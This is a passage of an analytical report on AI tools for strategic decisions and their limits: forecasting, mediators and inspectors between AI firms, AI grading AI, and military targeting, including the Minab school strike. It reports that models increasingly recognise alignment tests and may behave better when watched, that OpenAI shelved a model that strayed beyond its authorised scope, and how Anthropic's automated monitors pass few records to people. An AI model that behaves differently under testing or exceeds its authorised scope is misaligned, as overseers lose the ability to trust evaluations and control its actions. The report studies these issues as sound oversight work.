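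The numbers can look more reliable than they are. Suppose that serious misuse follows the release in 30% of 400 runs. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 400), or about 2.3 percentage points, but this measures only how much the simulation varies from run to run. If the game master underestimates how quickly criminals adopt new tools, all 400 runs share the mistake, and another 4,000 would not correct it. Forethought acknowledges the problem and suggests replaying historical situations and comparing near-term results with forecasts, but concedes that nobody can fully check a scenario about 2030 until then.

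A reader with experience in scenario planning commented on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* that the main value of such planning often comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future. If software did this for them, leaders might lose the skill of imagining possible futures and feel less connected to the people who will live in them. They might also choose from too short a list of options, because nobody with unwritten knowledge of the situation had helped write it. The reader did not consider these problems fatal.

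The objection is based on experience, not an experiment, but it is plausible, especially for a board that may have to improvise when events don't match any scenario. As a compromise, directors could write their own scenarios first and then use the software to look for what they missed. This also needs testing, because in Ming's small forecasting study, the people who used a model to check a guess they had already made did worst.

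**Automated open-source analysis.** Open-source intelligence is analysis of information that anyone can obtain, such as company accounts, job advertisements and public statements. In Forethought's design, the system keeps a database of facts and earlier inferences about organisations and people. When a news story appears, the system compares it with the database, works out what each party stands to gain, and gives the user a short list of possible explanations with the evidence for each. If a rival announced that it had paused training, the board could see whether the rival's hiring and electricity contracts fitted the claim.

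These tools work least well on companies' most important plans, which the board most needs to know about, because companies hide them. A rival that knew about the tools could also publish selected facts to skew their results. Since language models can easily produce plausible explanations, the system may present a guess as a finding. Forethought suggests starting with subjects on which the truth later becomes known, such as company earnings, so that the tool can build a track record.

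Some tools warn users before a likely mistake. Forethought calls them "guardian angels". They run in the background and read a user's messages, drafts, calendar and earlier commitments, checking for common mistakes, such as legal or security problems, and for signs that the user is tired or rushed. Depending on how serious the problem seems, the tool does nothing or shows a discreet cue, a question or an explicit warning. With the user's agreement, it could also alert a trusted third party. A director about to approve a release at midnight might see a reminder that the board had promised to wait for a second security review.

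Because serious mistakes are rare, even a fairly accurate tool can give mostly false alarms. Suppose that five of a company's 1,000 decisions are serious mistakes, and that the tool catches four of them but also objects to 5% of the sound decisions. About 50 of its 54 warnings are then false alarms. After that many, people may ignore the next warning or switch the tool off. Forethought therefore expects such tools to need high reliability before users will tolerate them.

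All of these tools also need someone inside the organisation to fund them and risk their reputation on them. Forethought worries that the people who would benefit most from help examining their own thinking may be the least likely to seek it, and thinks this could matter a great deal for leaders in governments and AI companies.

### Tools for agreements between rivals

Two AI companies might be willing to pause training if each could be sure that the other had paused too. They would have to find terms that both accept, and each would have to check that the other was following them.

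Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine helps groups find common ground. Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested it with a total of 5,734 participants in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Members of small groups first wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted many possible group statements, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picked the one with the broadest predicted support. The members then criticised the statement, and the machine revised it.

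The researchers compared the machine's statements with those of participants who acted as mediators. Group members preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Members' opinions tended to move closer together after the process, and a test with a representative sample of the British public gave similar results. However, the machine's lead was modest, and the human mediators were not professionals. The participants also had little reason to lie about their opinions, whereas rival companies have secrets and a great deal of money at stake. The study is therefore better evidence that AI can draft a compromise than that it can negotiate one between competitors.

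Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a system for more difficult negotiations. Each side has its own AI agent, which reads background documents, asks what its side wants and chooses a negotiating strategy. The agents talk to a neutral AI mediator, which receives private information from both sides and searches for a deal without sharing it. Each agent returns to its side when it has a proposal or is unsure what its side would want on an important issue.

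Companies can still gain by lying to a mediator that keeps their answers secret. Suppose company A would accept a pause of at most six months and company B wants one of at least two. A mediator that splits the difference proposes four. If A claims a limit of three months, the mediator proposes two and a half, which suits A better. If B also falsely demands at least five, the mediator reports that no deal is possible, although any pause between two and six months would have suited both. Forethought cites mathematical results showing that no mediator can remove this incentive entirely without giving up many good deals, so a designer can only try to make lying rarely worthwhile.

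*LLMs as trusted mediators* applies the idea to AI companies. Each company would send an encrypted account of its progress and its position to a language model running on secure hardware. The hardware would supply cryptographic proof that it was running the agreed code, so the companies would not have to trust any person or organisation to run the mediator. The proof would show that the mediator had handled their statements in the agreed way, but not that the statements were true.

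The technology is also immature. *Scaling Trust*, a programme document from the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes cryptography for computing on private data as improving quickly but not yet practical for many applications. ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes exploratory work, funded by the agency, in which Samuele Marro and his colleagues study whether AI agents that distrust each other can design, negotiate and follow contract-like rules.

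An AI inspector would tell one company whether another has kept an agreement, without revealing the other company's secrets. In Forethought's design, companies A and B jointly engage the inspector and agree on the questions it should answer, such as whether A has trained a model above a certain size since March. The inspector reads all of A's data and asks for anything that seems to be missing. It then reports its answers to both companies, along with how complete its access was and whether anyone tried to mislead it. Afterward, the inspector's operator deletes A's data.

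The design fails if A can show the inspector convincing fake records, such as a set that omits one data centre. Forethought suggests that developers start by testing whether a system can distinguish a real company's records from counterfeit ones. It thinks a really useful inspector would be technically difficult to build because the inspector would have to be very reliable. Choosing a model is also difficult because some of the most capable models belong to the companies that the inspector would examine, and B would be unlikely to accept an inspection of A by A's own model.

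Human inspectors already face some of these difficulties. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, had privileged access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement, much as B would have to trust the AI inspector's. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An agreement that depends on a question like "Is AI speeding up this company's research?" may therefore lead to disputes even if the inspector sees everything. Inspectors are better suited to questions with countable answers, such as how many chips a training run used.

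| Tool | Already in use or tested | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Deep briefings | Chatbots and research assistants that summarise documents | Briefings that draw on a company's private records and test its options |
| Forecasts on request | Forecasting systems that enter tournaments or sell to clients | A search tool that rewrites any question and flags its own weak subjects |
| Scenario planning | Language models that write scenarios and play roles | Simulations with a proven link to real outcomes |
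| Open-source analysis | Language models that combine public records | A lasting database that explains each new event |
| Warnings | Some of the components | A reliable monitor for leaders' decisions |
| Mediation | The Habermas Machine and some facilitation services | Mediation between rivals with secrets |
| Negotiation agents | Early research | Agents secure enough for high-stakes bargaining |
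| Inspection | Human assessors with privileged access | An AI inspector that reads everything and reveals only its findings |

### What AI developers already do

AI developers already use AI to produce evidence about their own work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index in September 2026. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic drew on Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic's own models then rated the work.

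In August 2026, 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development was rated AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was rated AL3 or above, where Claude at least collaborates with people, and none was rated AL5. Anthropic presents the index as information for the public, governments and researchers. People would still have to decide what index value, if any, should make a company slow down.

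The index alone is not enough for that decision, because the same 26% is compatible with very different rates of progress. Suppose the shares refer to working time. If the work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). If Claude also made the remaining work 1.5 times as fast, research would go about twice as fast (1.5 / 0.74). The index is also a poor measure of the quality of Claude's decisions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to pursue.

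It is hard to get calibrated answers by asking staff how much faster AI makes them work, according to research cited in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The review also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before AI automates all of it. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an outside researcher estimated with low confidence that Anthropic's Mythos model made work about 1.55 times as fast, well short of fourfold. A board that believed the fourfold figure might conclude that it had far less time to prepare for the next model.

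AI also determines which evidence about Anthropic's agents reaches people. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. According to Mint, an automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect. The monitor analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked over 21,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. A separate system reviews records of the agents' work afterwards. It flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review and passes about 50 to people.

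Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that one or two records per thousand are flagged, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million records a week. The automated review passes about 50 of these to people, or roughly one in every one or two million. Nobody could read them all, and the software may choose the right 50. But Anthropic's leaders will learn about a new kind of misbehaviour this way only if the software ranks it near the top.

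In September, Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. It is unclear from the public account which executives or committees had the final say, or whether AI systems helped to design or grade the tests. The case is therefore an example of a company acting on test results, but not clear evidence that AI decision support improved the choice.

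The case also qualifies Forethought's view that slowing AI down usually requires consensus. A company can decide by itself to hold back its own model, although it cannot make its rivals wait.

### When a developer's model judges that developer's models

A company that wants to release a model has an interest in favourable test results. If it grades the tests with its own model, it also chooses the grader's instructions, its version and the threshold for raising an alarm. These choices can bias the results even if nobody cheats. For example, staff might try three sets of instructions and keep the one that seems to give the fewest false alarms, which may also be the one that misses the most real problems.

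The direction of the bias is less obvious for the R&D Automation Index. A high figure makes Claude look very capable to investors, but it also gives regulators a reason to intervene. Outsiders therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that Anthropic wants the figure to be high. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

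A grader may also share the weaknesses of the model it grades, particularly if the company trained both on similar data. Suppose that 20 of the 4,000 transcripts in the board's safety tests contain real help with a cyberattack, and that the grader catches 60% of them, the twelve in the example. Another grader that was equally good but made unrelated mistakes would catch about five of the remaining eight. If it had the same weaknesses as the first, it would flag the same twelve, and the board might take this agreement as confirmation even though it had learned nothing new.

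Using another company's model as the second grader would help, although models from different companies may still share some weaknesses. People could also read a random sample of the transcripts that the grader passed. If eight harmful transcripts remained among 3,988, a sample of 300 would have slightly less than an even chance of including at least one. Finding none would therefore be weak evidence that there were no rare failures, and the board would have to arrange for people to read many more transcripts or accept the uncertainty. The same method would work for the index. Researchers outside Anthropic could rate a random selection of projects without seeing the model's ratings, and Anthropic could publish how often the two sets of ratings agreed.

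Even a perfect grader can judge only what the model did in the test. In a METR note from November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor used AI agents to examine 19 tests of alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap. A model that recognises a safety test might behave better in it than in ordinary use.

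Unsafe models that recognise a test and behave well weaken the evidence from a pass much more than the evidence from a failure. Suppose a test fails 90% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones. A pass then divides the odds that a model is unsafe by 9.5 (0.95 / 0.10). If half of the unsafe models recognise the test and behave well, it fails only 45% of them, and a pass divides the odds by 1.7 (0.95 / 0.55). A failure still multiplies the odds by nine (0.45 / 0.05). OpenAI's bad result for GPT-6.1 Astra is more credible than a good result from the same tests would have been, both for this reason and because it went against the company's commercial interest.

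Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own staff. These evaluators could check how the company chose its grader and read transcripts that the grader passed. They would not be wholly independent. METR, for example, accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it free access to models. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to return has a reason to avoid offending it. Terms that the company cannot change after seeing the results would reduce this problem. METR secured one such term for its assessment of Anthropic, the right to disclose that the company had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence.

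## Tools for military targeting and command

Most tools for decisions about AI development are still designs, but armed forces have already used targeting software in several wars. Militaries keep most of the records secret, so much of what the public knows comes from unnamed officials, companies that sell the software, or the forces that use it.

### From sensor data to an approved target

A targeting support system first merges data from many sources, such as satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted calls, onto one map. To do this, it has to determine which reports concern the same object. If it mistakes two rocket launchers for one, the map will be missing a target, and if it counts one launcher twice, commanders may send aircraft after a launcher that doesn't exist.

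It can also count the same evidence more than once. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% chance that the warehouse in the earlier example holds rockets, and that a report of rockets is four times as likely if the warehouse holds them as if it doesn't. One report raises the probability to 31%, and three independent reports raise it to 88%. If all three repeat the same informant's claim, the probability should still be 31%, but a system that can't trace reports to their origin will show 88%.

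The system then looks for objects using a detector that developers have trained on labelled images. The detector scores each object in a new image for how closely it resembles, say, a launcher. Someone has to choose the score above which the system reports a detection. With a lower threshold, the system misses fewer launchers, so fewer stay in use, but it also mistakes more buses for launchers, and those buses may end up on the target list.

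CSET warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, and that deception and the availability of sensors can skew the data an army collects. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that the US military's Maven system identifies objects with roughly 60% accuracy, based on Defense Department data. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told the outlet that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the enemy camouflages them.

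Next, the system compares what it has found with databases that describe each site and its users. It nominates targets, ranks them by importance or urgency, and may suggest a weapon for each. Targets that the system overrates tend to rank near the top, so a commander who sees only the top of the list sees a disproportionate share of them. Suppose ten targets are equally important, but the system's estimates vary randomly around the true value with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the estimate for the top-ranked target will be about 15 points too high.

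Finally, the system presents the targets for approval. Maven's map outlines potential targets in yellow, and friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue. The outlines don't show how old the information behind them is, and a school that the database lists as a naval base would get no blue outline.

Errors get through because each step usually treats the previous step's output as fact. A later check can catch them only if it draws on different information. According to Bloomberg reporting in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), the US military's official database, MIDB, is the national source for both target lists and no-strike lists. If MIDB describes a school as a military site, the school can appear on the target list and be missing from the no-strike list, and comparing the two lists would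 not reveal the error.

### Language models that summarise intelligence and draft plans

Language models produce prose rather than the labels and scores that detectors produce, and their mistakes look different. To summarise intelligence, software typically searches for documents that match the analyst's question and passes them to the model, which writes an answer. The search may miss the most important document. The model may leave out a caveat such as "according to one source", confuse two people with the same name, or add a plausible detail that appears in none of the documents. CSET adds that language models can fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. Links to the sources let a reader check what the summary contains, but they don't reveal documents the search missed.

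To draft courses of action, a planner gives the model the commander's aim, the available forces, the enemy's known positions and a deadline. The model writes several plans, each with tasks for the units. Staff can check whether the fuel and ammunition would last, but the plans may all share a weakness. If they all depend on the same bridge, for example, the commander has no plan that works without it.

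In the spring of 2026, a faulty AI-assisted report almost led to a military operation, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). CNN published the article on 18 September, relying on four anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) and Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* repeat CNN's account, so they don't independently confirm it.

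As Ynetnews retells the story, an analyst at US Special Operations Command entered information about a Chinese ship's cargo into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts and produced the false finding that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials examined the report more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it.

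The second use of AI added no evidence, but it made a chatbot's guess look like the reports that commanders normally trust. Officials caught the error by asking where the claim came from. If the report had stated that a chatbot identified the cargo, they might have asked much earlier.

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and it is unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one. One source said the report "almost started a war", but that is a judgement about how China would have reacted to a boarding. Another said that such errors had happened before. The number of AI-assisted reports that analysts circulate is unknown, so nobody can calculate an error rate or tell whether analysts make more mistakes with a chatbot than without one.

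### Maven, the Gospel, Lavender and Delta

The US Defense Department started Project Maven in about 2017, with Google as its developer. Google declined to renew the contract in 2018 after its employees protested, and the software company Palantir took over. Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines more than 150 kinds of data, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), another Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times. The system also helps commanders coordinate operations after they choose targets.

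The best-known claim about Maven's efficiency is that about 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell that had employed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The claim comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a CSET report on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. If the comparison is fair, the work took about one hundredth of the staff.

This comparison measures how many staff a unit needs to process targets at a given rate, not how many of the targets were correct or how many civilians the strikes would have killed. The corps developed its methods largely in exercises, while the Iraq cell worked in a real war, and communications and sensors improved in the two decades between them. The figure is good evidence that a unit with modern software can work with far fewer people, but not that AI alone explains the difference.

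Israel's army has used a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings and other structures as targets in Gaza. Another system, Lavender, rated Gaza's residents by how likely they were to be militants and marked as many as 37,000 of them as suspects, according to six Israeli intelligence officers interviewed for *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call. Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male.

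According to the officers, the army had checked a sample and found Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. If this rate held for all 37,000 people it marked, about 3,700 were marked wrongly. The number of suspects also depended on the rating the army required, so lowering that threshold could supply more targets without any new intelligence.

The army disputed this account. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definition. The officers described practice, while the army mainly described its rules, so both accounts could be partly true. Records of how long analysts spent on each target and what material they opened would help settle the matter, but the army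 has not published them. The six officers may not be typical of everyone who used the system.

Ukraine's Delta system combines drone video, satellite images, sensor data and human reports on a shared digital map, so that units can see what their neighbours have found. Ukrainian forces also use AI to detect vehicles in drone video. Delta mainly helps with the early stages of a decision, and an error there can spread quickly because many units rely on the same map.

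### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a large air campaign against Iran. Military Times, citing the Washington Post, reported that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the same period. The software may therefore not have generated the coordinates for many of the targets.

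Maven reportedly included Anthropic's Claude. According to Military Times, Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Drafting justifications is risky because a lawyer who receives a polished argument for a strike may review that argument instead of asking what it leaves out, particularly if the argument and the target recommendation rely on the same database entry.

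*AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract after the company refused to remove its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reports that the attack on Iran used Anthropic's tools within hours of President Trump's announcement that the government would stop using them. A military that has built a tool into its planning may find it hard to stop using that tool at short notice, even on the president's orders.

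Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, confirmed that AI helped his staff process large amounts of information. He said people kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Military Times' more detailed account of what Claude did lacks similar official confirmation.

### The Minab school strike

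On the first day of the campaign, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, while press accounts range from more than 150 to nearly 200. At least 123 of the dead were children, according to the Los Angeles Times. By 11 March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) had attributed the strike to a US "targeting error".

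The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that walls separated the two by about 2017, and a 2018 image shows painted walls and a soccer pitch. The school had its own website. In 2019, a US analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to MIDB. Others reviewed the building several times over the following years, but nobody corrected the database.

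Before the war, staff entered the site into Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility, along with other potential targets. According to people involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. Preparing target lists used to take hours, but with Maven, staff did much of the work in several minutes.

The officials said some Centcom personnel expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding problems in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both statements may be accurate, and a wrong record could go unchecked because those staff relied on the software to check the data while Palantir relied on the government.

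Reviewers who might have caught the mistake were also absent. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, and Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. Commanders chose to leave that team out of planning, and no one on it reviewed the school, although such reviews had become routine in recent years. Military doctrine offers another, optional check called target vetting, in which officials look at new imagery and at disagreements about what a site is. A former senior intelligence official said it would be "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the opening day of a campaign.

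In Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign rejected the idea that AI was responsible. Their argument is strong, because people left the wrong record in the database for years and people approved the strike. But this doesn't show that Maven made no difference. Staff might have checked the site more carefully if they had expected less of the software, or if preparing the list had taken longer. However, reviewers had repeatedly missed the error even with years to find it. There isn't enough public evidence to say whether the strike would have happened without Maven.

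The claims about AI's part in the strike have very different support.

| Claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| US missiles hit the school | Strong: officials in the Pentagon inquiry and UN investigators agree, though the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility |
| The military database misdescribed the site | Strong: officials describe the error, and satellite images show that the site had changed |
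| Maven recommended the site as a target | Moderate: people involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg so anonymously |
| Staff relied too heavily on Maven to catch errors | Moderate: the same officials say so, but Palantir denies that its software was at fault |
| Claude ranked the school or drafted a justification for the strike | None specific to this target |
| AI chose the school and no person decided to strike it | None: Cooper says that people make the final decisions |

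EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's inquiry into the strike was still unpublished on 23 October. Retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision, which is plausible but is not a finding of the inquiry. Even if he is right, that person may have seen nothing to suggest that the site was a school.

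### What the tools could improve

Minab is also an argument for better software. The warning about the site was in a system that the targeting staff did not use, and a tool that searched both systems might have found it. Some targeting experts hope that automatic comparison with public sources such as Google Maps will flag similar errors for people to review. This check would be useful because it doesn't depend on MIDB.

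After the strike, Palantir added features to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and check for grounds to disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) also reports that Centcom tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Neither account shows how well the new checks work. Testers could plant known errors in a copy of the database and count how many the software finds and how many accurate records it wrongly flags.

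A commentary in War on the Rocks, an online publication on defence and strategy, proposes a more ambitious version in which a separate AI raises legal, ethical and strategic objections to each recommendation, such as that a target is close to a cultural site or that an ally would object. Some of the time AI saves would then go towards improving the decision. However, if the second AI relies on the same faulty record as the system that nominated the target, it may miss the same mistake.

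Software could also help people use less force. Marine Insight describes a Chinese system that helps coastguard commanders judge what another vessel intends, such as whether it is fishing or probing their defences. In simulations, the system identified intentions correctly 89.6% of the time, compared with 68.5% for an existing rule-based system, and use of lethal weapons fell from 0.3% to zero. The gain in accuracy is large, but the fall in lethal force is harder to interpret, because even 1,000 simulated encounters without lethal force would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 0.3%. Real crews may also behave in ways the simulation's designers did not anticipate.

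Staff could spend the time these tools save on checking targets, which would protect civilians, but an armed force can also employ fewer people or strike more targets instead.

### More accurate strikes and more destruction

Even if a tool makes each strike more accurate, it can increase the total harm by making more strikes possible. Total civilian deaths can be written as

D = r × t × h

where r is the number of strikes per day, t is the length of the campaign in days, and h is the average number of civilian deaths per strike. Suppose a force carries out 20 strikes a day and kills two civilians per strike, or 40 civilians a day. A new tool halves the deaths per strike, but also finds enough targets for 100 strikes a day. The force now kills 100 civilians a day, although its record per strike has improved.

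Software that lowers the error rate in targeting can still increase the number of mistaken targets if it also makes the target list longer. If 3% of 100 targets are wrong, there are three mistakes. If software reduces the error rate to 1% but the list grows to 1,000 targets, there are ten.

This argument holds even if nobody breaks the law. International humanitarian law forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and commanders generally judge this separately for each attack. A thousand strikes could each pass this test and together destroy much of a city. War on the Rocks adds that a lawful strike can be unwise, for instance because it would end ceasefire talks. Under British doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether it should go ahead. Faster target production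 gives both advisers more cases, and the policy adviser has no fixed rule to apply to them.

The argument depends on whether a shortage of targets limited the number of strikes. A force with only 50 missiles a day can use a longer target list to choose better targets, but not to fire more missiles. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, said in a 2023 interview that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that an AI-assisted system produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. The army attacked about half of them. The shortage of targets had probably been an important limit before, and some other limit had replaced it.

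Supporters of faster targeting can reply that it may shorten a war and so save lives overall, despite a higher daily toll. In the example above, a 30-day campaign at the old pace would kill 1,200 civilians, while a ten-day campaign at the new pace would kill 1,000. But supporters would need evidence that more strikes would make the enemy give up sooner, and a targeting system's accuracy is not evidence of that. The war in Gaza that began in October 2023 lasted about two years despite rapid target production, though nobody knows how long it would have lasted with fewer strikes.

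Commanders can prevent better targeting from increasing total harm by limiting civilian deaths across the campaign as well as in each strike. In the example, a force that killed one civilian per strike and accepted no more than 40 civilian deaths a day would have to stop after 40 strikes each day, even if lawful targets remained on the list.

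## Speed and the time left for deliberation

Whether faster software gives people more time to think depends on three lengths of time. Preparation time is how long people and machines take to collect evidence and draw up options. Deliberation time is how long the person deciding can spend thinking about them. The deadline, which events set, is the point after which a decision comes too late. For a single decision,

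deliberation time = time until the deadline − preparation time

Suppose the rockets in the warehouse will leave in six hours, and the commander's staff need five hours to prepare the options. She has one hour to think. A tool that does the staff's work in half an hour gives her five and a half hours. But the enemy may notice that strikes now come sooner and start moving the rockets every hour. After the half hour spent preparing the options, she then has only half an hour to think, less than she had without the tool.

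The gain can also disappear if the number of decisions grows. If a force has to approve 1,000 targets in 24 hours, a single approver working without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. If each target needs a 30-minute review, the reviews take 500 hours of work, which requires about 21 reviewers working at any time, or 63 people on eight-hour shifts. If half of the targets arrive in the first four hours, the force needs 63 reviewers working at once during those hours to keep up.

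These figures are illustrative and don't describe any actual war. US forces reportedly hit about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, but the public doesn't know how many people approved the targets or how long they spent doing so. Staff had prepared some of the targets before the war began.

Thorough review might require fewer people than it seems. If 20 people with Maven can do the work of 2,000, adding 63 reviewers would still leave the staff at about 4% of its former size. A force could also spend more time on doubtful targets than on routine ones. Spending two minutes on each of 900 routine targets and two hours on each of 100 doubtful ones would take 230 hours, or about ten reviewers at a time. This works only if the force can tell which targets are doubtful. The school in Minab would probably have counted as routine, because the database described it as a military site.

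*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes inherent shortages of time, such as those caused by a missile's short flight, from induced ones, which superiors create by expecting people to keep up with the software. Its example of an induced shortage is Israel's targeting in Gaza. An anonymous source told +972 Magazine that the work was like a factory and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. The Israeli army disputes much of the magazine's reporting on its AI systems. If the source is right, commanders could have given staff more time to review targets just by changing how they measured performance.

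Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, fears that such pressure will reduce human judgement to a procedure that people complete without reflection. She wants armed forces to give operators the time, training and authority to question recommendations. Adding reviewers can give each of them more time when the decisions are separate, but it can't give more time to one person who has to decide, such as a president choosing whether to launch nuclear weapons.

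### Boyd's cycle and the value of speed

Armed forces often justify faster decisions by citing Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Boyd drew on air combat, where a pilot observes the other aircraft, orients himself by working out what its movement means, decides on a turn and makes it. The turn changes the situation, so he observes again. If the pilot completes the cycle faster than his opponent, the opponent keeps responding to a position the pilot has already left. Boyd's followers generalised this into the claim that the faster side wins.

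Homeland Security Newswire's *Untying the Ooda Loop* argues that the US military is shortening the cycle in a way that destroys it. In its account, software first merges observing and orienting into instant recognition. Eventually, a prediction backed by an algorithm's confidence score leads straight to action, and no feedback corrects the prediction. The article does not test this argument, but arithmetic supports its concern about feedback. If a force completes a cycle every ten minutes but needs a day to learn whom a strike killed, it acts 144 times before it can correct a mistaken assumption.

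Boyd's claim holds up best in tactical defence. If a missile flying at 300 metres a second appears over the horizon 25 kilometres from a ship, the crew have 83 seconds before it hits. If they need 40 seconds to identify it, they have 43 left for deciding and firing, while a tool that identifies it in five seconds leaves them 78. The missile's speed and distance set the deadline, so using the tool doesn't shorten it. But if 20 missiles arrive together, the crew have about four seconds for each, which is too little for a person to consider them individually. The captain's judgment then matters mainly beforehand, in deciding when the ship's defences may fire by themselves.

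Speed can be harmful in a crisis that both sides want to end without war. A government that wants its rival to back down needs the rival to understand its actions and have time to respond, whereas a pilot in combat wants his opponent to be confused. On 16 October 1962, President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Many of his advisers at first favoured an air strike. He deliberated in secret until the 22nd, when he announced a naval blockade, and the two sides reached a settlement on the 28th. His brother Robert, who took part in the deliberations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been very different and much riskier.

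Kennedy had that week partly because analysts had found the missiles before the Soviet Union announced them. Faster photo analysis would have given him more time, as long as he didn't also feel obliged to act sooner. Waiting was also risky because Soviet crews were readying more missiles to fire. Mackiewicz (2026) warns in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* that AI may accelerate crises and reduce the opportunities to calm them. The Cuban case makes this plausible, but it is only one crisis, and nobody can test how it would have gone at a faster pace.

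Waiting to make an irreversible decision is valuable if people will learn something in the meantime. In the earlier release example, where serious harm was 50 times as large as the benefit, releasing at once was worth 0.49 at a 1% chance of harm. Suppose another month of tests would catch 80% of dangerous models and pass every safe one. The board would then release a harmful model only 0.2% of the time, and its decision would be worth 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89. The board should therefore wait if the tests will be run and the delay would lose no more than 0.40, which is 40% of the benefit of a successful release.

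The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) reach a related result with a formal model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. When society can learn about a technology's risks over time, the best policy in their model is to adopt it slowly at first and then faster.

### Nuclear early warning

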